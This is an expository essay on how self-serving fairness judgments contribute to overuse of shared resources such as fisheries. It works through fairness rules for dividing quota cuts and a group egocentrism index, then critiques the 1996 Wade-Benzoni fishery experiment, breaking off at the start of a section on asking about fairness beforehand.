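# Egocentric Fairness Judgments and the Overuse of Shared Resources When Claims Are Unequal

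## Shared resources, unequal positions and biased judgments of fairness

Fisheries, rivers, pastures and aquifers are shared resources, which several parties draw on and can together use up. When the stock declines, the parties have to cut back and settle who gives up how much. People's judgments of what is fair tend to favour themselves. This is one explanation of why shared resources run down even among users who mean well. Each party takes what it sincerely thinks it deserves, and the total is more than the resource can replace.

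In a hypothetical case, two fleets fish the same shrinking stock of cod. The offshore fleet lands 60,000 tonnes a year and the inshore fleet lands 40,000. Biologists put the sustainable yield, the largest total harvest that leaves the stock able to regrow to its present level, at 50,000 tonnes, so the total catch has to halve. The offshore owners propose that each fleet give up 25,000 tonnes, which leaves 35,000 for them and 15,000 for the inshore boats. The inshore skippers, whose villages depend almost entirely on the catch, propose equal shares of 25,000. A mediator might suggest that each fleet halve its own catch, to 30,000 and 20,000. Each proposal is a fairness rule, meaning a principle for dividing the resource or the cuts, and each treats the fleets equally in a different respect.

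### The resource dilemma

Long before anyone studied fairness in this setting, economists and psychologists had a theory that explained overuse by incentives alone. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) defines a social dilemma by three conditions: the selfish choice benefits the individual more than the cooperative one, whatever the others do; it always harms the others; and the total harm to them exceeds the individual's gain. A resource dilemma, or commons dilemma, is a social dilemma in which too many selfish choices threaten to deplete the shared resource. The standard example is Garrett Hardin's pasture (1968), where each herdsman gains by adding sheep, but the herdsmen together ruin the grass.

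Suppose an extra tonne of cod sells for $1,000 but reduces the value of later catches by $1,600, because those fish never breed, and the two fleets share that loss equally. The fleet that lands the tonne makes a net gain of $200, and the other fleet loses $800. If both land an extra tonne, each ends up $600 worse off than if neither had.

This calculation does not involve fairness. Two fleets with no opinion about what they deserved would also overfish, so a depleted stock is not in itself evidence that anyone's sense of fairness was biased.

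### When equal shares stop being obvious

People often do limit their harvests, and in the simplest laboratory dilemmas the amount they take is predictable. *Uncertainty in social dilemmas* (de Kwaadsteniet, 2007) reports that when group members have equal interests in the resource (a symmetric dilemma), most harvest an equal share. Five people who share 500 coins take 100 each. This rule is easy to calculate and defend, and it coordinates the group without discussion. In a small study, 39 students rated how well they could justify various harvests to the rest of the group. Those who knew that the pot held exactly 500 coins rated a harvest of 100 coins at 6.3 out of 7 and one of 150 coins at 2.9. Those who knew only that it held between 100 and 900 coins rated 100 coins at just 4.5 and found 50 coins easier to justify. So even when people have equal interests, the rule depends on knowing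 the size of the resource, which is seldom known for a fish stock.

In *Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons*, an analysis of bargaining over international environmental agreements, Parson and Zeckhauser (1995) explain that identical parties settle on equal cuts because each can make the same arguments for a lighter burden. The possible rules for sharing the burden also give the same result. If the two cod fleets had each landed 50,000 tonnes, then equal shares, equal percentage cuts and equal cuts in tonnes would all have given each fleet 25,000 tonnes, leaving only the total to argue about.

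In an asymmetric dilemma, the parties differ in past use, need, stake in the future or power, so different fairness rules prescribe different divisions. Parson and Zeckhauser observe that in negotiations over carbon emissions, Japan can point to how little energy it uses for its output, and Canada can point to its size and cold climate. They expect negotiators to favour the neutral-sounding principle that suits them, often sincerely. Compromising between these principles is difficult. A principle holds a deal together because it is simple and conspicuous, whereas with an arbitrary-looking ratio of cuts, such as their example of 1 to 1.32 to 1.73, all the parties are likely to keep pushing for a little more.

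Unequal parties can still agree on a common rule, although their inequality means they won't necessarily think of the same one first. According to Parson and Zeckhauser, equal percentage cuts are by far the most common principle in environmental agreements, and countries with very different economies have accepted them for sulphur emissions and for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes a 1982 bargaining experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which fairness rules conflicted. Two players had to divide 100 lottery tickets, each giving a one-in-a-hundred chance of a prize. In one version, the first player's prize was $20 and the second player's was $5. The $20 player argued for 50 tickets each, while the $5 player argued for an 80–20 split in their own favour, which would give both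 players the same expected winnings of $4. Bargaining failed more often when the $5 player knew both prizes.

The parties to a resource dilemma can have unequal claims or unequal power, and researchers do not always separate the two. Claims are unequal when the parties have different grounds for a share, such as the offshore fleet's larger past catch or the inshore villages' dependence on cod. Unequal power means that the parties differ in what they can take or see. A fleet has more power if it fishes last in the season, after learning what the other landed, or if no quota binds it, but neither advantage gives it much of a claim to more fish.

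In the literature, "power" can mean either a claim to a larger share or the ability to take one. Kopelman and colleagues review a 1993 experiment in which Mannix assigned the divisions of an organisation equal or unequal profit percentages and described the unequal groups as imbalanced in power. Those groups used resources less efficiently, needed more effort to reach agreement and excluded more members. But a higher profit percentage seems at least as much a claim ("the resource earns more in our hands") as an ability to take. The difference matters because the bias in fairness judgments affects how parties weigh the grounds for a share. A party that is able to take more but has no better claim may do so without judging what is fair.

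### Bias, greed and honest disagreement

An egocentric fairness judgment is a view of what is fair that is biased towards the person who holds it. The offshore owner makes one if he sincerely believes in equal tonnage cuts but would not if he owned an inshore boat. Greed means taking what one knows to be unfair. A greedy owner privately agrees that 35,000 tonnes is too much but lands it anyway. People can also disagree honestly about principles. Somebody may hold that need should outweigh history whichever fleet they belong to, even if that view costs them fish. In principle, one could separate bias from honest disagreement by swapping people's positions and seeing whether their opinions swap too. Separating bias from greed requires a way to learn what people think is fair when they gain nothing by saying so.

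People's conduct alone rarely shows whether their judgment of fairness is biased or they are pursuing their own interest. In a 1974 study by Van Avermaet, which Thompson and Loewenstein also describe, subjects worked on a questionnaire, learned how long another person had worked and how many sections that person had finished, and then divided $7 between the two of them. Subjects who were ahead on both measures kept $4.68, and those who were behind on both kept $3.33, only 17 cents less than half. Those who were ahead on one measure and behind on the other kept $3.98 on average, as one would expect if they counted whichever measure favoured them. But Van Avermaet had asked subjects to take their share without telling them it should be fair, so some may simply have wanted the money.

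It is unclear how far people notice the bias in themselves. In-Mind's *Fairness Judgments*, an overview for general readers, suggests that they are probably often unaware of it. The direct evidence it cites is an experiment by Ham and Van den Bos, who used reaction times to measure how strongly short descriptions brought ideas of justice to mind. A description in which "you" earn 1,400 euros and a colleague earns 4,100 for the same work did so more strongly than the same description about "he". This is some evidence that people register fairness to themselves automatically, but only weak evidence that a person who demands too much believes the demand is fair.

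### From household chores to strikes

The idea grew out of equity theory, the view in social psychology that people want rewards to be proportional to each person's contribution. In their 1978 account of the theory, Walster, Walster and Berscheid noted that the parties might disagree about what counts as a contribution. One partner may think his distinguished family name entitles him to more, and the other may disagree. They expected people with a stake in the outcome to settle such questions in their own favor.

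Ross and Sicoly (1979) found that people overestimate their own part in joint work. When husbands and wives each estimated their contribution to household tasks, the two figures generally added up to more than 100 per cent. People also claimed too much responsibility for bad things such as marital arguments, so vanity is not the whole explanation. Their own efforts may be easier to remember. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) point out that to stop dwelling on their own contributions, people have to dwell on other people's instead. If people want pay in proportion to effort, and each overestimates their own effort, each will also overestimate their own fair pay.

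Also in 1979, Messick and Sentis tested fairness judgments directly. They asked subjects to imagine that they had worked 10 hours while another person had worked 7 and received $25, and to say what they themselves should be paid. The average answer was $35.24, close to the $35.71 that the same hourly rate would give. With the roles reversed, so that the subject had worked the 7 hours for $25, the hours and the money were the same, but the average answer for the other person's 10 hours was $30.29, about halfway between equal pay and equal hourly pay. Messick and Sentis proposed that people start with a preference, try out several ways of reading "equal", and adopt the one whose result they like best. This produces the bias but also limits it, because people adopt only readings they can accept as fair. However, the money was hypothetical and the subjects had no opponent.

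Leigh Thompson and George Loewenstein studied the bias in a negotiation where it could harm both sides. In their first experiment, 42 business students formed 21 pairs and bargained over a wage, with one student in each pair representing the union and the other the management of a small steel firm. Both read the same five-page case. They exchanged written offers without speaking. If the offers had not met after two "days", a strike began, and its costs to both sides rose faster the longer it lasted. Before bargaining, each student privately wrote down what wage a neutral third party would think fair. Their course grade depended on the deal they struck, not on this answer, so they had little to gain by misstating their view.

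Students in the union role put the fair wage at $10.61 on average and students in the management role at $10.46. The 15 cents between them look trivial, but the gap varied from pair to pair, and the wider it was, the longer the pair stayed on strike. The fitted line was

strike days = 5.4 + 13.6 × (union's fair wage − management's fair wage, in dollars)

so that a gap of 15 cents goes with about two more days. The average strike lasted 7.4 days. On the cost formulas that the students worked with, a strike of that length cost the union about $640,000 and management about $1.56 million. A difference of 15 cents in the wage was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management, so the typical strike cost either side more than the typical disagreement about fairness was worth.

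The fairness gap accounted for about a quarter of the variation in strike length, but this is a correlation. The students named a fair wage first, so a long strike can't have hardened the opinions they gave. Some students may have been stubborn by temperament, which would explain why they both named a self-serving wage and held out for it.

The second experiment, in which 180 people bargained over teachers' salaries, came closer to a causal test, but its results were mixed. Thompson and Loewenstein gave some pairs extra background facts, which they had checked with other readers to make sure the facts favoured neither side. The facts raised the salary that the teachers' side thought fair from $25,122 to $25,273 but did not reliably change what the school board's side thought fair. People later recalled more facts that supported their own position (4.2 on average) than the other side's (3.5).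 When pairs judged fairness before bargaining, a larger gap between their judgments again predicted a longer strike, with a correlation of 0.50.

The extra facts widened the disagreement but did not make strikes longer. Unequal strike costs did not lengthen strikes either, and alone they did not reliably increase the bias. The fairness gap was widest when the board had the higher costs ($404), narrowest when the teachers did ($164), and in between when costs were equal. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) later provided firmer evidence on whether the bias causes impasse. It reviews experiments in which reducing the bias also reduced the number of failed negotiations. It also reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found the same bias and an effect on strikes.

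### What a commons adds

In a wage negotiation, biased judgments of fairness cause harm by delaying agreement. One contract cannot pay both $10.61 and $10.46, so the strike continues until at least one side changes its position. The cod fleets, however, can each take what they consider fair that year without having to agree. The offshore fleet can land 35,000 tonnes and the inshore fleet 25,000 in the same season. These claims are 0.7 and 0.5 of the sustainable yield, so together they equal 120 per cent of what the stock can replace. The extra 10,000 tonnes comes out of the stock that would have produced later catches.

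Bargaining may also bring the parties' judgments of fairness closer together. In the second strike experiment, the two sides' judgments of a fair salary differed by $355 among pairs who gave them before negotiating and by $170 among pairs who gave them afterwards. Exchanging offers may have helped people see the other side's view, or they may have adjusted their principles to fit a result they could not change. Fleets that never negotiate miss both effects, and they may learn of each other's claims only when fish become scarce.

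But two greedy fleets might also land 60,000 tonnes, as might two fleets that had not considered fairness and were following the incentives of the dilemma. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to ask the parties what they consider fair before they fish and then compare the answers with what they take. Wade-Benzoni, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman did this with a simulated fishery in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness in Asymmetric, Environmental Social Dilemmas* (1996).

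## How incompatible fair shares add up to overuse

Suppose four fleets fish one stock. Fleet A lands 2,000 tonnes a year, Fleet B 1,500, Fleet C 1,000 and Fleet D 500, for a total of 5,000. The sustainable yield is 2,500 tonnes. All four fleets accept that figure and want the stock to survive, so they only have to settle how to divide the cuts.

### Three rules for four fleets

Inarra and Skonhoft (2008), in *Restoring a Fish Stock*, treat dividing a fishery's total quota as a bankruptcy problem, the economists' name for dividing something among people whose claims add up to more than there is. The claims are past catches. Inarra and Skonhoft consider only rules that give nobody a negative quota or more than their claim.

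Under equal percentage cuts, each fleet halves its catch. Equal cuts in tonnes would take 625 tonnes from each fleet, but Fleet D lands only 500, so its quota would be minus 125. York College's *Bankruptcy Models* (2016), a teaching page, has a similar case, in which two creditors with claims of 20 and 140 take equal losses on an estate of 50, and the smaller creditor ends up paying in 35. Many people reject that result. If no quota can fall below zero, Fleet D gives up its 500 tonnes and the other three give up about 667 each. Under equal shares, each fleet would get a quarter of the yield, or 625 tonnes, but that is more than Fleet D catches now, so it keeps its 500 and the others get about 667 each.

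| Rule | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C | Fleet D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present catch | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 1,000 | 750 | 500 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Equal cuts in tonnes, none below zero | 1,333 | 833 | 333 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Equal shares, none above present catch | 667 | 667 | 667 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Each fleet's favourite rule | 1,333 | 833 | 667 | 500 | 3,333 |

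Each rule keeps the total catch at 2,500 tonnes (the quotas are rounded) if all four fleets follow it. But A and B do best under equal cuts in tonnes, and C and D under equal shares. If each fleet catches what the rule that favours it most allows, together they land about 3,333 tonnes, or 133 per cent of the limit. Equal percentage cuts are every fleet's second choice, which may help to explain why they are so common in environmental agreements.

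Each fleet can give a plausible argument for the rule it prefers. Fleet A can say that everyone should make the same sacrifice. Fleet D can use Inarra and Skonhoft's argument that small claimants are less to blame for overfishing, since there would be no shortage if every claim were small. Inarra and Skonhoft also object that quotas in proportion to past catches reward the boats that did most to deplete the stock. Formal tests of consistency don't determine which of the three rules to choose. Inarra and Skonhoft note that these rules are the only ones that meet a standard list of conditions, such as giving identical claimants identical quotas and giving the same shares whatever the unit of measurement.

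Disagreement about fairness makes overuse the normal result only if the fleets' principles depend on their positions. Suppose each fleet instead picked one of the three rules at random. Of the 81 possible combinations, 37 would put the total above 2,500 tonnes, 37 would put it below, and seven would make it exactly right, so the average over many such groups would be 2,500. Only one combination would produce a total of 3,333 tonnes. Honest disagreement about principles would therefore sometimes lead a group to overfish and sometimes lead it to leave fish in the water.

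The excess also grows as the necessary cut gets deeper. If the limit were 4,500 tonnes instead of 2,500, the shares claimed under each fleet's favourite rule would add up to 108 per cent of it, and if it were 1,000 tonnes, they would add up to 155 per cent. Fleets that put off cutting until the stock is in a worse state will therefore disagree more about what is fair.

### The group egocentrism index

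The group egocentrism index, *e*, is the sum of the shares that the parties each call fair for themselves:

e = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

where s₁ is the share of the total that party 1 thinks party 1 should have, and so on for all *n* parties. For the four fleets it is 0.53 + 0.33 + 0.27 + 0.20 = 1.33. An index of 1 means that the claims fit together, and an index below 1 means that they leave something unclaimed.

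The index measures shares, not tonnes, so whether fleets overfish also depends on the total they divide up. The four fleets agree that the safe total is 2,500 tonnes but still exceed it by a third. Fleets whose shares add up to exactly 1 will overfish if they all believe the limit is 3,000 tonnes. Fleets with an index of 1.2 will stay within the limit if they cautiously divide up only 2,000 tonnes, because they will then catch 2,400.

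To show bias, a researcher needs to average the index over many groups or swap the parties' positions. An index above 1 in a single group doesn't prove bias, because 37 of the 81 random combinations produce one. An index of 1 doesn't prove that everyone in the group is unbiased either, since one party's low claim can offset another's high one.

### What happens to the stock over time

The damage over many seasons depends on how the stock regrows and on whether the parties think of their fair amount as a share or a number of tonnes.

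Take a stock of 100 units, which is also the most that the water can support. After each harvest the remaining fish double, up to that ceiling. The safe harvest is half the stock, because if the parties take 50 units, the other 50 grow back to 100. If they take *e* times the safe harvest, they remove a fraction e/2 of the stock and leave 1 − e/2, which then doubles. So for any *e* between 1 and 2, each round multiplies the stock by 2 − e:

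stock after *t* rounds = 100 × (2 − e)ᵗ

With an index of 1.23, the stock shrinks to 77 per cent of its size each round, leaving about 4 per cent after 12 rounds. With an index of 1.11, it shrinks to 89 per cent each round, leaving about 25 per cent. The excess in the second case is about half as large, but nearly six times as many fish survive. With the four fleets' index of 1.33, less than 1 per cent would be left.

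The parties also land fewer fish overall. With an index of 1.23, they land 61.5 units in the first round, more than the safe 50. But by the end of the third round they have landed 145 units, while a group that took half the stock each round would have landed 150. Over 12 rounds they land 256 units, compared with 600 for the other group.

In this model the stock never quite reaches zero, because the parties reduce their catches as it declines. A skipper who has a crew to pay and a loan on the boat may think of a fair catch as a fixed tonnage instead. The stock then follows a different rule:

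next stock = 2 × (stock − harvest)

If the parties take 61.5 units from a stock of 100, they leave 38.5, which double to 77. They take 61.5 again and leave 15.5, which double to 31, too little for a third harvest of 61.5. Even a small excess eventually depletes the stock if the parties never adjust their harvest. A constant harvest of 51 units, only 2 per cent above the safe level, takes the stock from 100 to 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38, which is too little for a sixth harvest. If the parties instead took 51 per cent of the stock each round, they would still have 78 units after 12 rounds.

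Managers can limit the damage by setting the quota as a fixed fraction of the stock above a minimum level, a policy that Inarra and Skonhoft describe. With a minimum of 20 units and a fraction of 0.625, a full stock of 100 gives the usual quota of 50. Suppose the parties take 1.23 times the quota every round. The stock again falls to 77 after the first harvest, but it then levels off at about 57, because the quota shrinks faster than the stock. The fishery survives, but the parties then catch only about 29 units a round, more than two-fifths less than the usual quota of 50.

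### From unequal positions to a depleted stock

The proposed explanation is that the parties' unequal positions make it unclear which division is fair, so each party settles on the rule that favours it and harvests what that rule allows.

Unequal positions matter because the fairness rules then give different shares, as they did for the two cod fleets. But people have to see a difference as grounds for a larger share, and they may not see an advantage in power alone that way. Mantilla (2018), in *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas*, describes experiments in which people take turns requesting part of a common pool, and those who go early usually request more. When Suleiman and colleagues auctioned places in the queue or awarded them for quiz scores, the early players again requested more. When they assigned the places at random, the effect was much weaker. People seem to have treated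 an early turn as a claim to a larger share mainly when they felt they had earned it.

The more rules the parties can plausibly appeal to, the more their claims can exceed the limit. If the four fleets recognised only equal percentage cuts, their claims would add up to 100 per cent of the limit. If they also recognised equal cuts in tonnes, and each fleet chose the rule that favoured it most, the total would rise to 117 per cent. Adding equal shares as a third rule would raise it to 133 per cent. Another rule can't lower the total, because a fleet that would get less under the new rule can keep using its old one.

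In *Self-interest and fairness*, Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido found that people dividing money tended to apply whichever principle of justice paid them most. Their experiment used a dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to divide a sum between two people. Both had first earned the money by work that paid them at different rates, so there was more than one defensible way to divide it. Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido conclude that ideas of justice constrain people who would otherwise take as much as they could. On that reading, the people dividing the money may have knowingly chosen the principle that benefited them.

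Neuber (2021), in *Egocentric Norm Adoption*, has better evidence that the judgments are sincere. He finds that people tend to follow norms they themselves benefit from, even when their decisions affect only others. They gain nothing from such decisions, so greed is a poor explanation. Selective attention may be a better one, since Babcock and Loewenstein trace the bias in negotiations to people giving more weight to information that helps their own side.

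Neither experiment shows that people with a biased view of fairness overharvest. Fishers might believe their fleet deserves 1,333 tonnes and still land only 1,000, perhaps to avoid conflict or because an inspector is watching.

### Other reasons to take too much

A group can land 3,333 tonnes without any disagreement about shares. If all the fleets hold the same estimate of the limit, then

catch ÷ true limit = e × (estimated limit ÷ true limit) × (catch ÷ amount the fleets call fair)

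The four fleets reach 133 per cent because *e* is 1.33 and the other two terms are 1. They would land the same 3,333 tonnes if their shares added up to 1 but they believed the limit was 3,333 tonnes. They would also do so if they judged both the limit and the shares correctly but each took a third more than they thought fair. Overuse therefore has at least four possible explanations besides biased fairness judgments, and each leads to different predictions.

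| Explanation | If the parties' positions are equal | What should reduce overuse |
|---|---|---|
| Biased fairness judgments | The rules agree, so this cause disappears | Agreement on a single rule |
| Plain self-interest | Overuse continues | Penalties for taking too much |
| Expecting others to overharvest | Overuse continues | Reliable news that others are holding back |
| Uncertainty about the safe limit | Overuse continues | A more precise estimate of the stock |
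| Failure to understand regrowth | Overuse continues, even with a single owner | Teaching people how the stock grows |

Plain self-interest can explain why Hardin's herdsmen ruin their pasture, without any reference to fairness. As a general account, though, it predicts more ruin than occurs. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002) cite field studies collected by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in which many communities managed shared resources well. They add that such studies can hardly isolate the effect of any one factor, because several act together.

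Self-interest explains some of what people do in the laboratory. Kopelman and colleagues review a 1989 experiment by Bell and others in which players could draw on a common pool or steal from one another. When the experimenters made a penalty for overharvesting more likely, players overharvested less and stole more.

The gap between what people privately think is fair and what they take depends on whether they are selfish or biased. If Fleet A is merely selfish, it may think 1,000 tonnes is fair but land 1,333 or more, stopping only when another tonne is no longer profitable. If it is biased but cares about fairness, it will think 1,333 tonnes is fair and stop there, so it takes too much but still holds back when it could catch more.

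A fleet that thinks 1,000 tonnes is fair may take more because it expects the others to deplete the stock anyway. Its harvest should then depend on what it expects the others to do, regardless of what it considers fair. Mantilla describes a 2014 experiment by Botelho and colleagues in which the game ended for good as soon as the group's total request exceeded a stock of unknown size. Despite this threat, people made large requests early on and quickly used up the stock, as if they expected the others to end the game.

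Expectations about others' behavior are hard to separate from biased fairness as an explanation for overuse, because the same people can have both. Kopelman and colleagues report that overharvesting in the 1996 fishery experiment was associated with egocentric judgments and also with beliefs about what the other participants would do. Those beliefs are not necessarily the cause either, since someone who already intends to take a lot has a reason to say that everyone else will too.

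People who agree on equal shares may still take too much if they don't know how much they can safely take. In the standard experiment, five players each request part of a pool, and nobody gets anything if the requests total more than the pool holds. Mantilla gives the formula for the equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own request. If the pool holds exactly 500 units, equal requests in equilibrium are 100 each. If it holds anywhere from 465 to 535, players do best to split the guaranteed minimum, and each requests 93. If the range is wide, however, the minimum is too small to be worth settling for, and each player requests the largest possible pool divided by six (one more than the number of players). With a range of 250 to 750, players request 125 each, or 625 in total. With a range of 0 to 1,000, they request about 167 each, or about 833 in total, although the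 pool still holds 500 on average.

So a little uncertainty should make people cautious, and a lot should make them overharvest. Budescu and colleagues found in 1990 that requests rose as they widened the range to 500 and then to 1,000 units. When they later added narrower ranges, only 31 of 60 subjects showed the predicted fall and then rise in requests. In most of the 33 studies that Mantilla reviewed, uncertainty about the resource made groups less efficient. But Kopelman and colleagues cite Van Dijk and others, who found that groups sometimes set aside the uncertain information and relied on what they knew.

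Uncertainty about the size of a pool may also give people an excuse to take more. Kopelman and colleagues note that people overestimate a pool when its size is uncertain, and suggest that they may do so partly to justify a large harvest. They also cite Roch and Samuelson (1997), who found that uncertainty led people with selfish or competitive leanings to harvest more, while cooperative people harvested the same amount or less. If people were simply misjudging the size of the pool, it is not clear why the effect would depend on these leanings.

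If uncertainty is an excuse, people should harvest less when they have to explain themselves. In a pilot study, de Kwaadsteniet asked 48 people to imagine harvesting from a pool. Those who expected to justify their harvest to the group said they would focus less on their own outcomes (3.7 on a seven-point scale, against 4.6 for the rest). But they were only imagining the harvest, and a person who sincerely believed in a self-serving rule might defend it without embarrassment.

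**Failure to understand regrowth.** In the example with a constant harvest of 61.5 units, the stock drops from 100 to 77 after the first harvest. Somebody who expects it to drop by another 23 units after the second will predict a stock of 54, but only 31 will be left. The clearest evidence that people make this mistake comes from those who have a stock to themselves, because they have nobody to distrust and no shares to argue about. *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, a report on a Norwegian fishery experiment, describes 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, who were each the sole owner of a simulated fish stock. On average, they built up 60 per cent more fishing capacity than they needed and ran the stock down to 15 per cent below its best level. If people who share a stock run it down by a similar amount, biased fairness judgments may explain none of the overuse.

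A depleted stock fits any of these explanations. In *Behavioral patterns behind the demise of the commons*, 31 groups of Chinese and Spanish players harvested a virtual forest, and 29 of the groups cut too much. About half of those 29 had passed the point of no recovery or were on the way to it.

Comparing equal groups with unequal ones is helpful but not decisive, because unequal positions often change the incentives as well. A fleet that plans to leave the fishery in two years has a selfish reason to take more now, and may also have an unusual idea of what is fair. A better test would keep the stock, the payoffs and the information the same, change only what the parties think is fair, and measure whether their harvest changes.

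## The 1996 fishery experiment

Wade-Benzoni and colleagues had 180 business students, in groups of four, represent fishing associations. They modelled the roles on the crisis in the groundfish stocks off the north-eastern United States (groundfish are cod, haddock and other species that live near the seabed). In 31 of the groups the positions were unequal, with a larger and a smaller commercial fleet and a larger and a smaller recreational fleet. In the other 14 groups all four positions were the same. The safe total harvest was apparently 2,500 tonnes a year.

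Each group held a 30-minute conference, in which the students could discuss the crisis but not make binding commitments. Each student then chose a harvest in private, so someone could agree to a deep cut and then ignore it. The researchers also asked the students what they considered a fair share for their own fleet. Some of the asymmetric groups answered both before and after the conference, and the others only after it.

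### Unequal stakes in the future

Researchers have continued to use the exercise under the name SHARC (Shark Harvesters and Resource Conservation). *Cooperation in Multicultural Negotiations* (Kopelman, Hardin and colleagues, 2016) credits it to the 1996 paper and describes its payoffs, which presumably had the same form in the original. Each fleet's profit depends on its own harvest and on the total harvest. The commercial fleets start with a larger share of the catch, and their profits depend less on the resource. Every participant knows all the profit formulas.

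Suppose catching an extra tonne of fish earns any fleet $1,000 this year, but the damage to the stock reduces a commercial fleet's future profit by $200 and a recreational fleet's by $800. Both fleets still profit from overfishing, but the commercial fleet gains $800 per extra tonne while the recreational fleet gains only $200.

This difference in incentives could produce overuse by itself. In their 2002 review, Kopelman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mannix (1991) varied how fast a shared resource lost value. Groups with a discount rate of 12 per cent were more likely to form small coalitions that left other members out, and they ended up with less, both individually and as groups. Groups with a rate of 2 per cent increased their pool. Mannix suggested that the 12 per cent groups may have treated every round as if it were the last. A commercial fleet with little stake in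 the future stock is in a similar position, regardless of its views on fairness.

The 2016 paper describes the commercial fleets as having more power, meaning economic power. But no fleet in SHARC harvests last or has information the others lack. One fleet can base its claim on its past catch and another on its dependence on the fish. The fleets also differ in how much they lose if the stock declines. The same facts create the differences in both claims and losses, so bias is hard to separate from incentives.

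### What the students called fair

| | Asymmetric groups | Symmetric groups |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 124 | 56 |
| Group egocentrism index before discussion | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Index after discussion | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Average total harvest (tonnes) | 3,436 | 2,614 |
| Harvest as a percentage of 2,500 tonnes | 137 | 105 |

As the theory predicts, claims exceeded the available harvest by more when positions were unequal. The figure of 1.14 for the symmetric groups is harder to explain. These students had identical positions, so every fairness rule gave each of them a quarter. If ambiguity about the right rule were the only source of bias, they should have claimed 25 per cent each, but before the conference they claimed 28.5 per cent on average.

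Groups whose members had equal positions also showed 14 of the 23 percentage points of excess found in the asymmetric groups. Unequal positions added 9 points before the conference and 8 points after it. Discussion seems to have removed much of the overclaiming unrelated to unequal positions, but the part that inequality added hardly changed.

Even those 8 or 9 points are uncertain, because Wade-Benzoni and colleagues collected the symmetric data later. Random assignment allows experimenters to attribute a difference between groups to the treatment, as Kopelman and colleagues explain in their review. Students who took part later may have differed in how cooperative they were or in what they had been taught about negotiation. A small difference of that kind could shift the index by several points, but it would have to be much larger to explain the 822-tonne difference between the two average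 harvests.

Another problem is that the researchers measured ambiguity by the raw standard deviation of the students' answers, although the roles differed in size. If students disagree by about 10 per cent over what is fair for each fleet, the standard deviation is 100 tonnes for a fleet whose fair harvest is around 1,000 tonnes and 25 tonnes for one whose fair harvest is around 250. The larger fleet's position then looks four times as ambiguous, although the proportional disagreement is the same. Dividing each standard deviation by the average answer for that role would correct this.

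### How much of the excess the claims explain

Suppose every student in the asymmetric groups had aimed for a total of 2,500 tonnes and taken exactly the share that he or she called fair after the conference. The average group would have landed

1.11 × 2,500 = 2,775 tonnes

but it actually landed 3,436. The claims therefore account for 275 tonnes of an excess of 936, or 29 per cent. The other 661 tonnes must have come from students who took more than they called fair, who aimed for a higher total, or who did both. If they all took just their fair share, the total they had in mind would have to be about 3,100 tonnes. If they all accepted 2,500, they took about 24 per cent more than they considered fair.

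After the conference, some students may have understated what they thought was fair because they had just heard three other people object to their claims. Using the index from before the conference avoids this problem, but the implied harvest of 1.23 × 2,500 = 3,075 tonnes still leaves 361 tonnes, or nearly two-fifths of the excess, unexplained.

By the same calculation, students in the symmetric groups took almost exactly what they called fair. Assuming their safe limit was also 2,500 tonnes, their index of 1.03 implies a fair harvest of 2,575 tonnes, and they landed 2,614.

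The two kinds of group therefore differed mainly in how closely people kept to their own judgments. Their harvests differed by 822 tonnes, and the difference in the index after discussion accounts for about 200 of those. Unequal positions seem to have led people to take more than they thought fair, and biased fairness judgments can't explain that.

### Which fleets overfished

The larger commercial fleet harvested about 1,622 tonnes on average and the smaller one about 1,200. The recreational fleets averaged 474 and 188 tonnes. These averages add up to 3,484 tonnes, slightly more than the group average of 3,436. The two commercial fleets' combined harvest of 2,822 tonnes exceeded the safe limit even without the recreational catch.

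Both commercial fleets took more than equal percentage cuts, a neutral compromise, would have allowed, and both recreational fleets took less. If each fleet had acted on the fairness rule that favoured it most, the recreational fleets would have overharvested too, since they could have argued for equal shares of up to 625 tonnes each.

A simpler explanation is that the fleets responded to their payoffs. The fleets that overfished were those that lost least from a depleted stock, and the ones that depended on it most did not overfish. Some students in the recreational roles may also have reduced their own harvests to protect the stock because they expected the commercial fleets to take too much.

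None of this rules out bias among the commercial fleets. A student who represented the larger fleet may have sincerely thought that 1,622 tonnes was fair, given how much it had caught before.

### Did fairness judgments predict harvests?

Wade-Benzoni and colleagues used regressions to test how well fairness judgments predicted harvests. At the group level, egocentrism did not reliably predict the harvest. When they analyzed each role separately, the fairness judgments of students playing the large commercial fleet did not predict how much those students took either. This fleet landed nearly half of the total catch, so a link in this role would have mattered most.

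Given these two null results, the correlation between egocentrism and overharvesting that Kopelman and colleagues report in their 2002 review must come from the other three fleets. Two of those were recreational fleets, which did not overfish on average. A student managing a recreational fleet who had a more self-serving idea of fairness might take 220 tonnes instead of 188, but those 32 tonnes would contribute little to an excess of more than 900 tonnes.

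The null results are weak evidence too, because each role had only 31 students. At that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant by the usual test, and researchers would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more often than they would find it. They could easily have missed a modest link between fairness and harvest in the large commercial fleet.

Where students' fairness judgments and harvests were correlated, their motives may explain the correlation. The review reports a consistent finding that people with individualist or competitive motives harvest more from shared resources than cooperative people do. It also cites Samuelson (1993), who found that cooperators gave more weight to fairness and non-cooperators more to self-interest. A competitive student might therefore both name a large fair share and take a large harvest, without either causing the other. Measuring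 people's motives before assigning them to roles would help rule this out.

Students' expectations of how much the other fleets would take strongly predicted their own harvests. This result fits the idea that people overharvest because they distrust one another, although the students may merely have based their expectations on their own plans.

The 2016 study gives this explanation less support. Before and after a discussion, 181 managers representing recreational fleets stated how much they would harvest and how much they expected others to harvest. The correlation between the change in the harvest they expected from the commercial fleet and the change in their own harvest was 0.00. This test was narrower than the 1996 one because it looked at changes rather than levels, covered expectations about only one other party, and left out managers representing commercial fleets.

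### Asking about fairness beforehand

The asymmetric groups that answered the fairness questions only after the conference differed from those that had also answered them before it.

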